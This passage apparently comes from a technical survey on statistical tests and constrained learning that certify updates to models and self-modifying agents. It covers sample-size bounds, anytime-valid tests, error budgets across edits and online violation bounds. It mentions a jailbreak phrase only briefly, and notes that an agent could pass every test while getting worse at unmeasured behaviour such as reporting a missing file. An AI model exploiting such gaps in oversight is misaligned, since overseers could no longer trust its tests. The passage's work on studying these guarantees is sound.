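The table shows how much data this takes for a score between 0 and 1, using Hoeffding's inequality and a total error of 5%. It gives how many examples are needed for a model to pass if it scores two percentage points above a fixed minimum.

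| Test | Permitted error | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| A single test | 5% | 3,745 |
| Test 1 of an open-ended series | 2.5% | 4,611 |
| Test 10 | 0.045% | 9,620 |
| Test 100 | 0.0005% | 15,270 |
| Test 1,000 | 0.000005% | 21,015 |

The thousandth test needs less than six times as much data as a single uncorrected test, because the required sample size grows only with the logarithm of 1/αₖ. But fresh data for all 1,000 tests would take about 18.5 million examples, which is plausible for occasional releases but hardly for every gradient step.

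### Reusing the same held-out data

Sharing one held-out set among all the tests can reduce the number of examples needed. If the developer fixes all 1,000 candidates before testing any of them, 12,379 examples are enough for the same margin and total error. In training, though, each candidate depends on the results of earlier tests, so the search can gradually overfit to the held-out set, even without direct access to the examples.

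This damage is limited if the search learns only whether each candidate passed or failed. After k − 1 tests there are at most 2^(k−1) possible histories, and so at most that many versions of candidate k. Over 1,000 tests, this gives fewer than 2^1000 possible candidates. Dividing the 5% error among all of them requires about 870,000 examples, far fewer than 18.5 million. This count would not hold if the search saw exact scores, because many more histories would be possible.

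A developer may also want to stop a test as soon as the evidence is strong enough. An ordinary 5% significance test doesn't allow this, because if the developer checks the result after every example, the test will eventually reach significance even when the two models are equally good.

Anytime-valid tests solve this problem by treating the evidence as a bet. Suppose the developer looks only at fresh examples on which exactly one of the two models is right. The developer starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1.2 each time the new model wins and by 0.8 each time it loses. If the new model is no better, the expected stake never rises. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most one in 20, so the developer can stop at any time. If the new model wins 60% of these examples, the stake typically reaches 20 after about 150 of them. The test typically needs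 about 835 examples to meet the error limit for test 1,000.

### Agents that modify themselves

Recent work applies these tests to agents that rewrite their own instructions or code. *PACE* (2026) criticizes the usual practice of adopting an edit whenever it scores higher on a small held-out set, because over many rounds the agent keeps modifying itself in response to noise. *PACE* uses an anytime-valid test instead. It also argues that splitting an error budget requires knowing the number of tests in advance. That is true if the budget is split equally, but not if the kth test gets α/(k(k + 1)).

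A test for improvement can compare each version with the latest one. If every accepted edit is truly better, each version is better than all earlier ones, with no per-step tolerance to add up. But according to *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026), *PACE* controls the error for each candidate separately, so false acceptances can accumulate over a long run.

*SGM* (2025) instead assigns one error budget to the whole series of edits. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) combines such a budget with anytime-valid tests. Both face the rising evidence requirements shown above. The latter acknowledges that its agent may refuse all further edits indefinitely.

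To allow more progress, *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* relaxes the requirement by limiting the expected share of accepted edits that cause an unacceptable loss. A limit of 5% would permit an average of 50 harmful edits among 1,000 accepted ones, and the limit doesn't account for how much harm each one does. The method also accepts edits that may be slightly worse than what they replace. If each edit is compared with the latest version, these small losses can add up, as they do in gradient projection.

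An agent's edits can also change the situations it faces, for example by attracting different users or giving it new tools. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* includes a correction for this, but the correction requires a known limit on how much an edit can shift their distribution. The paper leaves open whether the overall guarantee holds under such shifts.

### Limiting the total violation

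Constrained online learning allows some violations and limits their sum. In each round t, the learner chooses a model θₜ and then sees a constraint gₜ(θ) ≤ 0, which can differ from round to round. If the model violates the constraint, the learner takes a gradient step of size η to reduce gₜ. Suppose every gₜ is convex with slopes of at most G, and one model θ* satisfies all the constraints. Then each violation gives

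‖θₜ₊₁ − θ*‖² ≤ ‖θₜ − θ*‖² − 2η gₜ(θₜ) + η²G²

Large violations bring the model closer to θ*, and the distance can't fall below zero, so there is a limit to how much violation can occur. With a starting distance D and η = D/(G√T), the total over T rounds satisfies

Σₜ max(0, gₜ(θₜ)) ≤ DG√T

If D and G are both 1, the total is at most 100 after 10,000 rounds, an average of 0.01 per round. The total can still grow without limit, and a single violation can be as large as 1. Algorithms that also pursue a new objective have similar guarantees, such as the bound on average forgetting from the drift-plus-penalty analysis mentioned in the opening section.

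The safe model θ* may also move as the constraints change. If it moves a total distance P, and no two models are more than D apart, the limit becomes G√(T(D² + 2DP)) with a suitable step size. With D and G still equal to 1, if the safe model moves 0.01 per round, the limit after 10,000 rounds rises from 100 to about 1,418. The limit on the average violation stays near 0.14 however long training continues, so the guarantee is useful only if the safe model moves slowly.

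Convexity is the harder condition to meet. It ensures that a step that reduces a violated constraint moves the model toward θ*. The loss of a deep network isn't convex in its parameters, so the same step might move the model away from every safe solution. A linear layer trained on frozen features can meet the condition. Certified boxes also work best in that setting.

### When keeping the old model isn't safe

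The certified regions, SCPO and the acceptance tests all allow leaving the model unchanged as a fallback. So as long as the current model meets the requirement, there is always a permitted choice, even if it means learning nothing new.

The fallback fails when circumstances make the current model unsafe. Suppose someone discovers a phrase that gets a language model to answer dangerous requests. Freezing the model preserves the flaw, and the repair may lie outside the certified box. The developer then has to write a new requirement, find a model that meets it, and compute a new box. The old certificate still holds for the old inputs but doesn't cover the new phrase.

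Someone still has to specify the requirement that a certificate or test checks. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues state that their framework doesn't address undesirable behavior that the user never considered. An agent could pass every test in an unlimited series and still get worse at telling its user about a missing file if none of the tests measured that.
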